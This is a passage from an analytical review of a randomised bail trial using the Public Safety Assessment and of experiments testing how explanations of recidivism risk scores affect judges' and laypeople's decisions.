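When given the assessment, the judge set cash bail more often if the framework recommended it and less often if it did not, so the overall rate of cash bail changed little. Agreement with the recommendation rose from 69.9% to 75.5%, an increase of 5.6 percentage points with a margin of error of about four points.

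The judge made the recommended decision in 70% of cases without seeing the recommendation, so agreement alone would greatly overstate reliance. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give 70% as the rate at which judges followed the assessment when they had it, but the 2024 table gives 70% as the rate when they did not have it.

The increase was eight points for recommendations of cash bail and three for recommendations of a signature bond. Without the assessment, the judge departed from 57% of the cash recommendations and only 15% of the signature recommendations, so many more decisions could move towards cash bail. If no decision moved away from the advice, seeing the advice reversed about 15% of the disagreements over cash recommendations and 23% of those over signature recommendations. Both figures are too imprecise to show which kind of advice the judge relied on more. They do show that this judge,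 like most of the laypeople in the online experiments, usually stuck with their own view when the advice conflicted with it.

### Effects for people who would commit violence

Imai and colleagues also asked whether the assessment helped the judge to be strict with the right people. They did this separately for missing court, new crime and new violent crime. For each outcome, they divided people into four types according to what it would take to prevent it:

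- **Safe:** the person would not do it even on a signature bond.
- **Easily preventable:** cash bail of up to $1,000 would prevent it.
- **Preventable:** only a larger amount would prevent it.
- **Risky:** the person would do it whatever the judge decided.

Nobody can observe a person's type directly, because each person receives only one decision. Imai and colleagues used age, sex, race, charges and criminal history to estimate how likely each person was to belong to each type. They estimated that 67% of people were safe with respect to missing court, and more than 90% with respect to violence.

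For missing court and new crime, the assessment had little overall effect on the bail decision for any type. For violence, Imai and colleagues found "suggestive, but inconclusive" evidence that it made decisions harsher for the three types who were not safe. This pattern appeared among men, and the assessment had little effect on decisions for safe men. Among women, it may have made decisions more lenient for all three outcomes, at every level of risk. The gap between men and women therefore widened, most clearly for violence, while differences between white and non-white men hardly changed.

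The result for violence concerns people who would go on to commit violence, and it does not isolate the effect of showing a judge the violence flag. The judge saw one printout and made one bail decision per person, and Imai and colleagues sorted the same people in three ways. Those who would go on to commit violence may also have had high scores for new crime, and those scores could have caused the harsher decisions.

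The estimates also rest on only 109 cases of violent activity, very few of them involving women, and on the assumption that the researchers' data include everything that affected both the judge's decision and the person's later behaviour. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that the judge sometimes had other information, such as how long someone had lived in the area. Their results were largely similar when they allowed for modest amounts of missing information, though less certain for women.

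### Outcomes that nobody sees

When a judge keeps someone in jail, nobody finds out whether that person would have committed a crime if released. This is the selective-labels problem, in which the decisions under study determine which outcomes appear in the data. Alexander D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives the example of a lender, who learns whether applicants would repay only if it approves them.

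In Dane County, 80 of the 1,410 people with signature bonds (5.7%) had a record of new violent activity, compared with 29 of the 481 with cash bail (6.0%). Perhaps the judge could not tell who was dangerous, or perhaps the judge set cash bail for more dangerous people and jail prevented some of their crimes. The two rates are consistent with either explanation. Cash bail is also not the same as detention, since some people pay it and go home, while some people with signature bonds stay in jail because another authority has asked for them to be held.

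Randomisation solves part of the problem. Ben-Michael and colleagues count a decision as a mistake if it is a signature bond for someone who then offends (a missed offender) or cash bail for someone who would not have offended on a signature bond (a false alarm). Missed offenders are visible in the records, but false alarms are not. However,

false alarms = share given cash bail − (share who would offend on a signature bond − share missed)

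The share who would offend on a signature bond is unknown, but chance assignment makes it about the same in both groups. When one group's false alarms are subtracted from the other's, it cancels out:

change in false alarms = change in cash bail + change in missed offenders

Imai and colleagues' counts give the following changes, in percentage points, when the judge had the assessment:

| Outcome | Missed offenders | False alarms | All mistakes |
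|---|---|---|---|
| New crime | −1.07 | −0.67 | −1.74 |
| New violent crime | +0.82 | +1.22 | +2.04 |

The totals have margins of error of about seven points for new crime and five for violent crime, so there is no good evidence that the assessment helped with one outcome or did harm with the other. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in mistakes for any outcome in their own analysis, which used slightly updated data. In those data, 25% of people had new criminal activity and 5% had new violent activity.

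The calculation assumes that the assessment affected defendants' behaviour only through the choice between a signature bond and cash bail. Judges in Dane County can also order defendants to be monitored, take drug tests or stay away from a particular person. If the assessment changed how often the judge used these conditions, it could have affected crime without affecting bail.

### The assessment without the judge

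The framework never decided a case by itself in the trial, so its performance is harder to estimate. The difficulty comes from cases in which the judge set cash bail but the framework recommended a signature bond. Among people whose assessment the judge did not see, 89 (9.4%) were in this position. Nobody knows how many of them would have offended on a signature bond, so Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated a range for the framework's performance, assuming at one end that all of them would have offended and at the other that none would. Including the people whose assessment the judge did see narrows the range, because the judge sometimes released similar people in that group.

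Even with that uncertainty, the framework alone would have produced more false alarms than the judge and, for violent crime, significantly more mistakes in total. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report the same pattern for recidivism, based on the version of the paper published in 2025.

Judging cash bail decisions by new violent activity alone is a weak test of how well the instrument predicts violence. The framework recommended cash bail for about 36% of people, because it also responded to the risks of missing court and of crime in general. The judge set it for 25% when deciding without the assessment. Only about 5% of people were recorded as having new violent activity, so nearly all cash bail counts as a false alarm on this measure, and recommending or setting it more often looks worse.

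Whether the judge or the framework does better also depends on the weight given to each kind of mistake. For violence, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge did better if unnecessary cash bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as a missed violent offender. If a missed violent offender is considered more than about three times as bad as unnecessary cash bail, the results are inconclusive. The framework alone was not clearly better at any of the weights they tried.

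The researchers also looked for groups in which giving the judge the assessment would be worthwhile. With new crime as the outcome, the best rule was to provide it only for people with the violence flag and fairly high scores on both other scales. This is weak evidence that the flag marks the cases in which advice is useful, because the researchers considered only rules that consistently favoured either higher or lower scores. Any rule favouring higher scores therefore had to include flagged people with the highest scores. The gain was also tiny, about one fewer mistake per 100 cases.

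### What the trial can show about the flag

The trial randomised the whole printout, so it contains no cases in which the judge saw everything except the flag. If decisions had changed sharply for people with a flag, the cause could have been the word "violent", the automatic recommendation of cash bail, the other scores or the list of earlier convictions.

Comparing flagged people across the two groups would still show how much the whole printout changed decisions about them, and researchers could compare that change with the one for unflagged people. Imai and colleagues plot the judge's decisions for flagged and unflagged people in both groups but give no figures for the effect. They describe the differences between the groups as small overall. The data are public, so other researchers could calculate those figures.

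Comparing flagged cases between the two groups would give an imprecise estimate. According to Ben-Michael and colleagues' 2021 paper, 16% of cases had a flag, or about 150 in each group. If the judge set cash bail for around half of them, the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 16 percentage points, twice the shift that the assessment produced among everyone for whom the framework recommended cash bail.

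Researchers could better estimate the flag's effect by comparing people with 3 and 4 points for violence, who are fairly similar but fall on opposite sides of the cutoff. In the group without the assessment, any difference in bail would reflect the judge's own view of the cases. If the difference was larger in the group with the assessment, the flag or the recommendation would be the likely cause. To separate those two, researchers could look only at people who scored 5 or 6 for missing court or new crime, because the framework recommends cash bail for them with or without the flag. Very few people would meet all these conditions, so the comparison would need the full 30 months of data or several courts.

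To find a better cutoff for the flag, Ben-Michael and colleagues' 2021 paper compared later violence, rather than the judge's decisions, between people in the two groups who had the same number of violence points. The method chooses the rule with the best result under the worst assumptions that the data allow. If a new violent crime is considered less than 11 times as bad as flagging someone, the method raises the cutoff from 4 points to 6, which would remove 95% of the flags. If it is considered worse than that, the method keeps the existing cutoff.

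That result is weaker evidence against the flag than it seems. If 95% of flagged people would lose their flag, only about 15 people in the trial had 6 points. The estimated effect of the assessment on violence jumped by more than 40 percentage points between people with 5 points and people with 6, which is probably noise in so small a group. Because of this jump, the method treated the effects of flagging people below the current cutoff as almost completely unknown. The recommendation to flag fewer people therefore comes largely from the assumed harm of a flag, not from evidence that the flags did no good.

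A judge who expected a flagged person to commit a violent crime would usually have found no such crime in the records. About 300 people had a flag and 109 had new violent activity, so even if all 109 had been flagged, only about 36% of the flags would have been followed by violence. The other flags were not necessarily false alarms, because jail may have prevented some violence.

### Overrides in violent cases

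Most of the Dane County judge's departures from the assessment were lenient. After seeing it, the judge gave signature bonds to 162 people for whom the framework recommended cash bail and set cash bail for 70 for whom it did not. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that overrides are frequent in other courts too, and describe research on whether judges are right to depart from an algorithm when a case involves violence.

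Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied 62 bail judges and found that a minority did better than the algorithm's recommendations. To find out why, they collected details the algorithm did not use from the case reports. The more successful judges were significantly less likely to release people when there were aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult victim. The less successful judges were significantly more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which did not predict future misconduct particularly well. Some judges therefore seem to learn something useful from the details of a violent case.

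An earlier study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues suggests more caution, because it found that judges gave too much weight to the current charge. Judges tended to release high-risk people whose current charge was minor and to treat low-risk people as high-risk when the charge was serious. Release rates were nearly the same for people with predicted risks of 48% and 75%.

The two findings are compatible because the seriousness of a charge can mislead judges on average, while details such as who the victim was and what happened help the judges who know how to use them. The outcome being measured also matters. Kleinberg and colleagues mainly measured failure to appear in court, and someone charged with a violent crime may be dangerous without being likely to miss a hearing. Jailing that person could therefore look like a mistake in a study of missed hearings but sensible in a study of violence.

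The Public Safety Assessment counts a violent charge towards the flag but leaves out details of the incident. A judge who releases a flagged person after reading the police account might have noticed that the incident was minor, or might not believe the flag. Bail records do not distinguish between these reasons. Angelova and colleagues' results concern judges who were stricter in violent cases than others, so they don't show whether lenient overrides of a violence flag are usually right. Researchers would need to know what happened to the flagged people whom judges released, and estimate what those they jailed would have done if released.

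## Explanations of risk scores for judges and laypeople

A judge who sees a violence flag may not know which facts triggered it. An explanation supplies those facts, or other information about why the instrument gave the score. Supporters of explanations hope that people who understand a score will notice its mistakes and follow it when it is right. In experiments with risk scores so far, explanations have rarely changed people's decisions or made them more accurate, and no experiment has compared explanations for predictions of general and violent recidivism.

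### Three ways to explain one score

In a hypothetical case, police arrest a 35-year-old man for shoplifting. He has one earlier conviction for burglary, a felony, and one for theft, a misdemeanour. He served a jail sentence for the burglary and missed a court date last year. He has no other pending charge and no record of violence. The Public Safety Assessment gives him 5 of 13 points for risk of a new crime, which convert to a score of 4 out of 6. He gets 1 of 7 points for risk of a new violent crime, so he receives no violence flag.

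The simplest explanation lists the factors behind the score. For example, if a defendant has 5 points for risk of a new crime, 2 might come from having both a felony and a misdemeanour conviction, 2 from a past jail sentence and 1 from a missed court date. This list is exact because the assessment only adds up points. With more complicated models, software has to estimate how much each fact contributed.

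A counterfactual explanation describes how the result would differ if a fact were different. If the man had another charge pending, he would have 8 points and a score of 5, and Dane County's rules would recommend cash bail instead of a signature bond. In general, if x stands for the defendant's facts and f(x) for the instrument's output, the software looks for altered facts x′ that

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

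Here y′ is a different output, and d measures how far the altered facts are from the real ones. The solution is the smallest change to the facts that would produce y′.

A fairness explanation compares an instrument's performance across groups. It might show that, among defendants predicted to commit a new crime, 65% of white defendants but only 55% of Black defendants are rearrested. This would give a judge reason to put less trust in a prediction of crime for a Black defendant, but it would not explain why a particular defendant received his score.

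An explanation can also be wrong. The documentation for COMPAS describes a weighted sum in which every year of age counts the same. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) found that this description did not fit the scores of Florida defendants. In their reconstruction of the formula, an extra year of age lowers the raw score for violence about five times as much at 20 as at 40, but lowers the score for general recidivism less than twice as much. A judge who relied on the documentation would therefore misunderstand the violence scores of young defendants in particular. Rudin and colleagues cannot confirm their reconstruction because the formula is secret. They argue that courts should use models simple enough for a judge to calculate by hand, and other research has found such models to be just as accurate.

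### More reliance and better reliance

An explanation can make people follow advice more often without helping them recognise good advice. Suppose a participant and an instrument disagree about 100 defendants, and the instrument is right about 64 of them, as in the 2019 experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues.

| | Switches to the instrument's answer | Switches that were right | Final correct answers |
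|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 20 | 13 | 42 |
| The explanation makes all advice more persuasive | 40 | 26 | 48 |
| The explanation helps the participant spot good advice | 20 | 18 | 52 |

Persuasion alone improves accuracy here only because the instrument is right more often than the participants. If the instrument were less accurate than the participants, the same persuasion would reduce their accuracy. Participants who can tell good advice from bad are more accurate while switching to the instrument's answer half as often.

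Studies of other tasks suggest that explanations often persuade people to follow advice. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people more likely to adopt a chatbot's answer, whether or not it was correct. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants made 6,400 predictions using records from a census dataset and a student dataset. They followed the machine more often when its prediction came with a neutral explanation, but their accuracy did not change.

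People may also like explanations that do not help them. In *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), a study of predictive policing, participants rated visual and mixed-type explanations as more useful than no explanation. But no type of explanation detectably affected whether they trusted the system appropriately.

### Judges and hypothetical defendants

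Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, showed counterfactual explanations to eight sitting American judges, who all worked in districts that used the Public Safety Assessment and had been on the bench for an average of 16 years. In video calls of about an hour, the judges thought aloud as they decided cases with invented defendants, completing an average of 4.4 cases each.

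The judges saw the scores for missing court and new crime, the violence flag, and a recommendation from A (release without conditions) to F (no release). After a judge decided, the screen listed each change to a single fact about the defendant that would alter the recommendation. In one sample report, the recommendation for a man arrested for public intoxication was D, release with a meeting every two weeks.

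| Hypothetical change | New recommendation |
|---|---|
| One recent missed court date instead of two or more | B |
| No earlier sentence to jail or prison | C |
| Aged 21 or 22 instead of 23 or older | E |
| Another charge pending | F |

Yacoby and colleagues wanted to know whether such a list would affect a judge's trust in the instrument. A judge might take the recommendation of D less seriously after learning how much it depended on one missed court date. But the judges nearly always mistook the listed changes for new facts about the defendant. One asked whether the man now had only one missed court date. Others could not understand how the same person's situation had become both better and worse. When a list included a pending charge, a judge wanted to know what the charge was.

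Judges revised their decisions to fit the changes listed in the counterfactuals while they believed those changes to the defendant were real. When the researchers explained that nothing about the defendant had changed, the judges ignored the list and kept their original decisions. The last four judges had a longer, interactive lesson on counterfactuals beforehand, and nearly all of them could explain the idea correctly, but they still misread the lists in actual cases and then ignored them.

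Yacoby and colleagues suspect that the judges objected because of their legal training. Judges often ask whether a victim would have been hurt if the defendant had acted differently, but not what they would decide if the defendant had a different past. The list was evidence about the instrument, though the objection is partly sensible, since a judge has to decide about the actual person. One judge recognized this use of the list and said that a jump from B to E because of one fact would raise doubts about the instrument's arithmetic.

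The explanations therefore changed no decisions once the judges understood them. Accuracy could not be measured, because the defendants were invented and had no real outcomes. Yacoby and colleagues give no figures for confidence, although one judge reported feeling "more firmly convinced I was right". With only eight judges, the study could have missed a minority who would respond differently. If 30% of all judges would change a decision after seeing such a list, there would be about a 6% chance of finding none among eight. A judge who mistakes a hypothetical conviction for a real one could jail someone because of it, so the initial misunderstanding is worrying in itself.

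The study also shows how an explanation can make it unclear which outcome is being predicted. The counterfactuals applied to the final recommendation, which combined the risks of missing court, new crime and new violent crime. A past missed court date counts towards the first two, so a judge could not tell from the list of counterfactuals which risk had changed the recommendation. All the defendants in the first round faced non-violent charges, so few could have had a violence flag. The study therefore provides little evidence on how judges would react to an explanation of the flag.

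The judges' remarks suggest that violence mattered to them. They looked first at the seriousness of the charge and at the violence flag, and several paid little attention to the two numerical scores. One considered the assessment "totally not valid" for domestic violence. Another objected that a young man with a single charge had scored 2 for "new criminal activity". Yacoby and colleagues interpret this as surprise that someone with no record scored above the minimum, probably because of his age. The judge also seems to have thought that "new criminal activity" referred to the current charge instead of a future one. A list of the factors behind the score could have explained the 2, but the confusion about which charge was meant called for a clearer name for the outcome.

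### Lists of factors and their tone

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen tested lists of factors on a much larger group. Their 1,156 Mechanical Turk participants each judged how likely 40 real defendants were to be arrested before trial or fail to appear in court. The study combined these into one outcome, and 32% of the defendants were arrested, failed to appear, or both. Participants did not predict violence separately.

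Green and Chen randomly assigned 191 participants to see no risk estimate, 200 to see the instrument's percentage estimate, and 174 to see the estimate with a list of the facts that had notably raised or lowered it. The other participants tried different ways of using the estimate. On the usual Brier scale, where lower is better, participants who saw no estimate averaged 0.250 and those who saw only the estimate averaged 0.226. The instrument alone scored 0.197. Participants who also saw the list did better than those who saw no estimate, but not significantly better than those who saw only the estimate.

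The experiment could still have missed a modest benefit. Judging by the effect sizes Green and Chen report for other conditions, it could reliably detect only improvements of about 0.012 or more, half the improvement from the score itself. Even that figure assumes that each person's 40 predictions were independent of one another. By contrast, asking people for their own estimate before showing them the score, with no explanation, lowered the average to 0.218, a significant improvement on the score alone.

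Green and Chen measured reliance with a version of the weight of advice. For people who saw the list of factors, they used the average estimate of participants without a score as the starting point. People relied on the instrument less when its prediction was better, whether they saw the list or only the score. Green and Chen do not report whether the list raised or lowered reliance on average.

This perverse pattern may arise because people resist reassuring advice. Fogliato and colleagues found that people gave less weight to advice that was lower than their own estimate. The Brier score is best for confident predictions that turn out right, so an instrument that seldom predicts very high risks will get most of its best scores on low-risk defendants. If Green and Chen's participants also gave less weight to low predictions, they would have relied least on the instrument where it scored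 best, whether or not they saw a list of factors.

In a parallel experiment on loan applications, people who saw the list did rely on the instrument more when it was better. This was the only such result among the ten combinations of task and condition, so it could be due to chance. It could also mean that income and credit scores are easier to reason about than criminal records. The list did not help people judge how well they or the instrument were doing. In both experiments, their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

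In *Do Expressions Change Decisions?*, Okoso, Yang and Baba (2025) varied the tone of an explanation but kept its content the same. Their 215 Mechanical Turk participants predicted the risk of a Florida defendant "committing another crime within the next 2 years" on a scale from 1 to 10. For each defendant, a language model had written a score and a reason, such as age or earlier offences. The researchers used only defendants whose score from the model matched their COMPAS score.

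Each participant judged the same ten defendants three times. They saw no advice the first time, and the second time they saw the score and the reason for it in a neutral tone. The third time, the tone of the reason depended on the participant's group and was neutral again, formal, authoritative, casual or humorous. The humorous version for a 51-year-old charged with drunk driving described him as "more into knitting than committing crimes".

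The tone had no detectable effect on how much people changed their estimates between the second and third rounds (p = 0.95). It had an overall effect on confidence (p = 0.042), but no two tones differed significantly. Okoso and colleagues do not report accuracy. Still, of the 135 participants who noticed the change in tone and gave a relevant answer, 55 said it affected their decisions and 59 said it did not. One found the casual tone "more human and trustworthy", and another thought it inappropriate for such a serious subject.

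The experiment was poorly suited to detecting an effect of tone. By the third round, participants had already seen and responded to the same score for the same defendant. The groups were also small, with 35 people in the casual group and 59 in the neutral one, so comparing them could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more. Okoso and colleagues counted changes in either direction, so their measure can't show whether people moved towards the advice or away from it. The score and the reason also first appeared together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of adding the reason.

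### Statements about fairness

In Green and Chen's experiment, a list of factors did not remove racial bias. Participants rated Black defendants' risk too high and white defendants' risk too low compared with the instrument's estimates. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested whether seeing a chart of the machine's bias would make people fairer.

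The participants were 48 Americans recruited through Prolific, half Black and half white, with equal numbers of men and women. They read profiles based on the Florida records and decided whether to grant each person parole. They also predicted whether the person would "commit another crime within 2 years", so both the prediction and the decision concerned crime in general.

Everyone worked under three conditions, in varying order: without advice, with a recommendation to grant or deny parole, and with a recommendation plus the fairness chart. The researchers had no real system and made up the recommendations, which were right exactly half the time. The charts, which they generated with random numbers, purported to show how strongly the system was biased, against which racial group, and how much each kind of information contributed. The charts presented bias as a difference between groups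 in how often recommendations to deny parole were right.

| | No advice | Advice | Advice and fairness chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Correct decisions | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Agreement with the advice | – | 58.9% | 56.6% |
| Denials of parole that were correct | 45.3% | 53.5% | 62.8% |
| Average gap in accuracy between Black and white candidates | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
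| Gap expected from chance alone | 27 points | 19 points | 14 points |

The chart did not significantly change agreement with the advice, overall accuracy or confidence. Agreement fell by 2.3 percentage points from 58.9%, with a margin of error of about 4 points. Someone who ignored the advice would have agreed with it half the time, so participants relied on it only slightly even without the chart. Because the advice was no more accurate than chance, the experiment could not show whether a fairness chart helps people follow good advice. The agreement figure also combines charts showing high bias with charts showing low bias, although a sensible user would trust the advice less when the chart shows high bias.

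Daish and colleagues conclude from the shrinking gaps between groups that the chart made decisions fairer. But the number of cases also doubled from one condition to the next, and fewer cases produce larger gaps by chance. The last row of the table gives the average gap for a participant who has no bias and is right 60% of the time about both races. With eight cases, such a participant judges four people of each race, so one extra mistake moves the gap by 25 points. In all three conditions, the observed gaps are no larger than chance would produce. Daish and colleagues report that a simulation before the study found no significant effect of the differing numbers of cases, but they give no figures from it.

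The rise in correct denials is doubtful for a similar reason. Exactly half of the parole candidates had reoffended, so anyone who made more right decisions than wrong ones must also have been right in more than half of their denials. Yet participants without advice were right in 60.2% of their decisions and only 45.3% of their denials. This could happen if participants who denied nobody parole counted as zero in the average. More participants would deny nobody with 8 cases than with 32, so the average would rise with the number of cases even if people's judgement stayed the same.

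Participants rated the system less usable with the chart (65 out of 100) than without it (73). When asked what the chart showed, they identified the amount of bias correctly 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time. An experiment with equal numbers of cases in each condition and a real instrument would be a much better test of whether the chart is worth using despite these drawbacks.

### Explanations that seem not to fit the outcome

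The effect of an explanation may depend on how the outcome is worded. If a judge learns that the invented shoplifter's score is based on old convictions for burglary and theft, a prediction that the shoplifter will commit another crime becomes more believable. If the same list accompanied a prediction of violence, the judge might well question whether burglary is relevant. The explanation could then increase reliance under the general wording and reduce it under the violent wording, even if the wording made no difference without an explanation.

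This is a hypothesis, since no published experiment appears to have varied both the explanation and the outcome wording. Portela and colleagues, for instance, showed the main factors behind a prediction only to people who answered the question about crime in general.

The problem could arise with real instruments. The COMPAS inputs imply that a young, unemployed person who was first arrested at an early age can get a high score for violence without any arrest for violence. An accurate list of factors would make this obvious to a judge, who might reject the score for that reason.

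Rejecting risk-assessment advice would often be a mistake. *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction* (2015) gives the rates at which American prisoners released in 1994 were rearrested within three years. In the paper, "violence" means offences such as robbery and aggravated assault, and excludes domestic violence, sexual violence and killings.

| Fact about the prisoner | Arrested for any offence | Arrested for violence |
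|---|---|---|
| All prisoners | 59% | 19% |
| Earlier arrest for violence | 67% | 26% |
| Earlier arrest for a property offence | 67% | 22% |
| First arrested at 17 or younger | 73% | 27% |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 71% | 25% |
| Aged 40 or older at release | 41% | 9% |

Being arrested at a young age predicts later violence about as well as a previous arrest for violence does. A previous arrest for a property offence also predicts violence. Since 67% of the prisoners had such an arrest, the figures imply that about 13% of those without one were later arrested for violence, compared with 22% of those with one. In relative terms, a previous property arrest raises the risk of violence at least as much as it raises the risk of crime in general.

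These figures show that a fact can predict violence without sounding violent, but they do not settle how a judge should assess the shoplifter. Many prisoners with an arrest for a property offence had also been arrested for violence, which could account for much of the difference. His risk could be lower than the average for people with a property record, and at 35 he is past the most dangerous age. A bare list of factors leaves the user to guess how each one relates to violence. Adding the rates might work better, because the user could then see that people first arrested as children are more often arrested for violence later.

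The effect could also be the reverse, since a list that included two earlier assaults might make a prediction of violence more convincing than a prediction of crime in general. An experiment would therefore need to include both defendants whose main factors sound violent and defendants whose main factors don't. Researchers could randomly assign participants to one of four groups, with general or violent wording and with or without the list, and compare the weight of advice. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between the list's effects under the two wordings, they would need about 125 people in each group. Detecting a difference half that size would take about 500 in each group.

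Choosing which list of facts to show raises the same problem as choosing which percentages to show. COMPAS calculates its two scores from partly different inputs, so one list could not describe both accurately, and with two accurate lists, the facts would differ as well as the wording. A single model in which the same facts raise both risks would largely avoid this problem, if the researchers checked that each fact mattered about equally for both outcomes.
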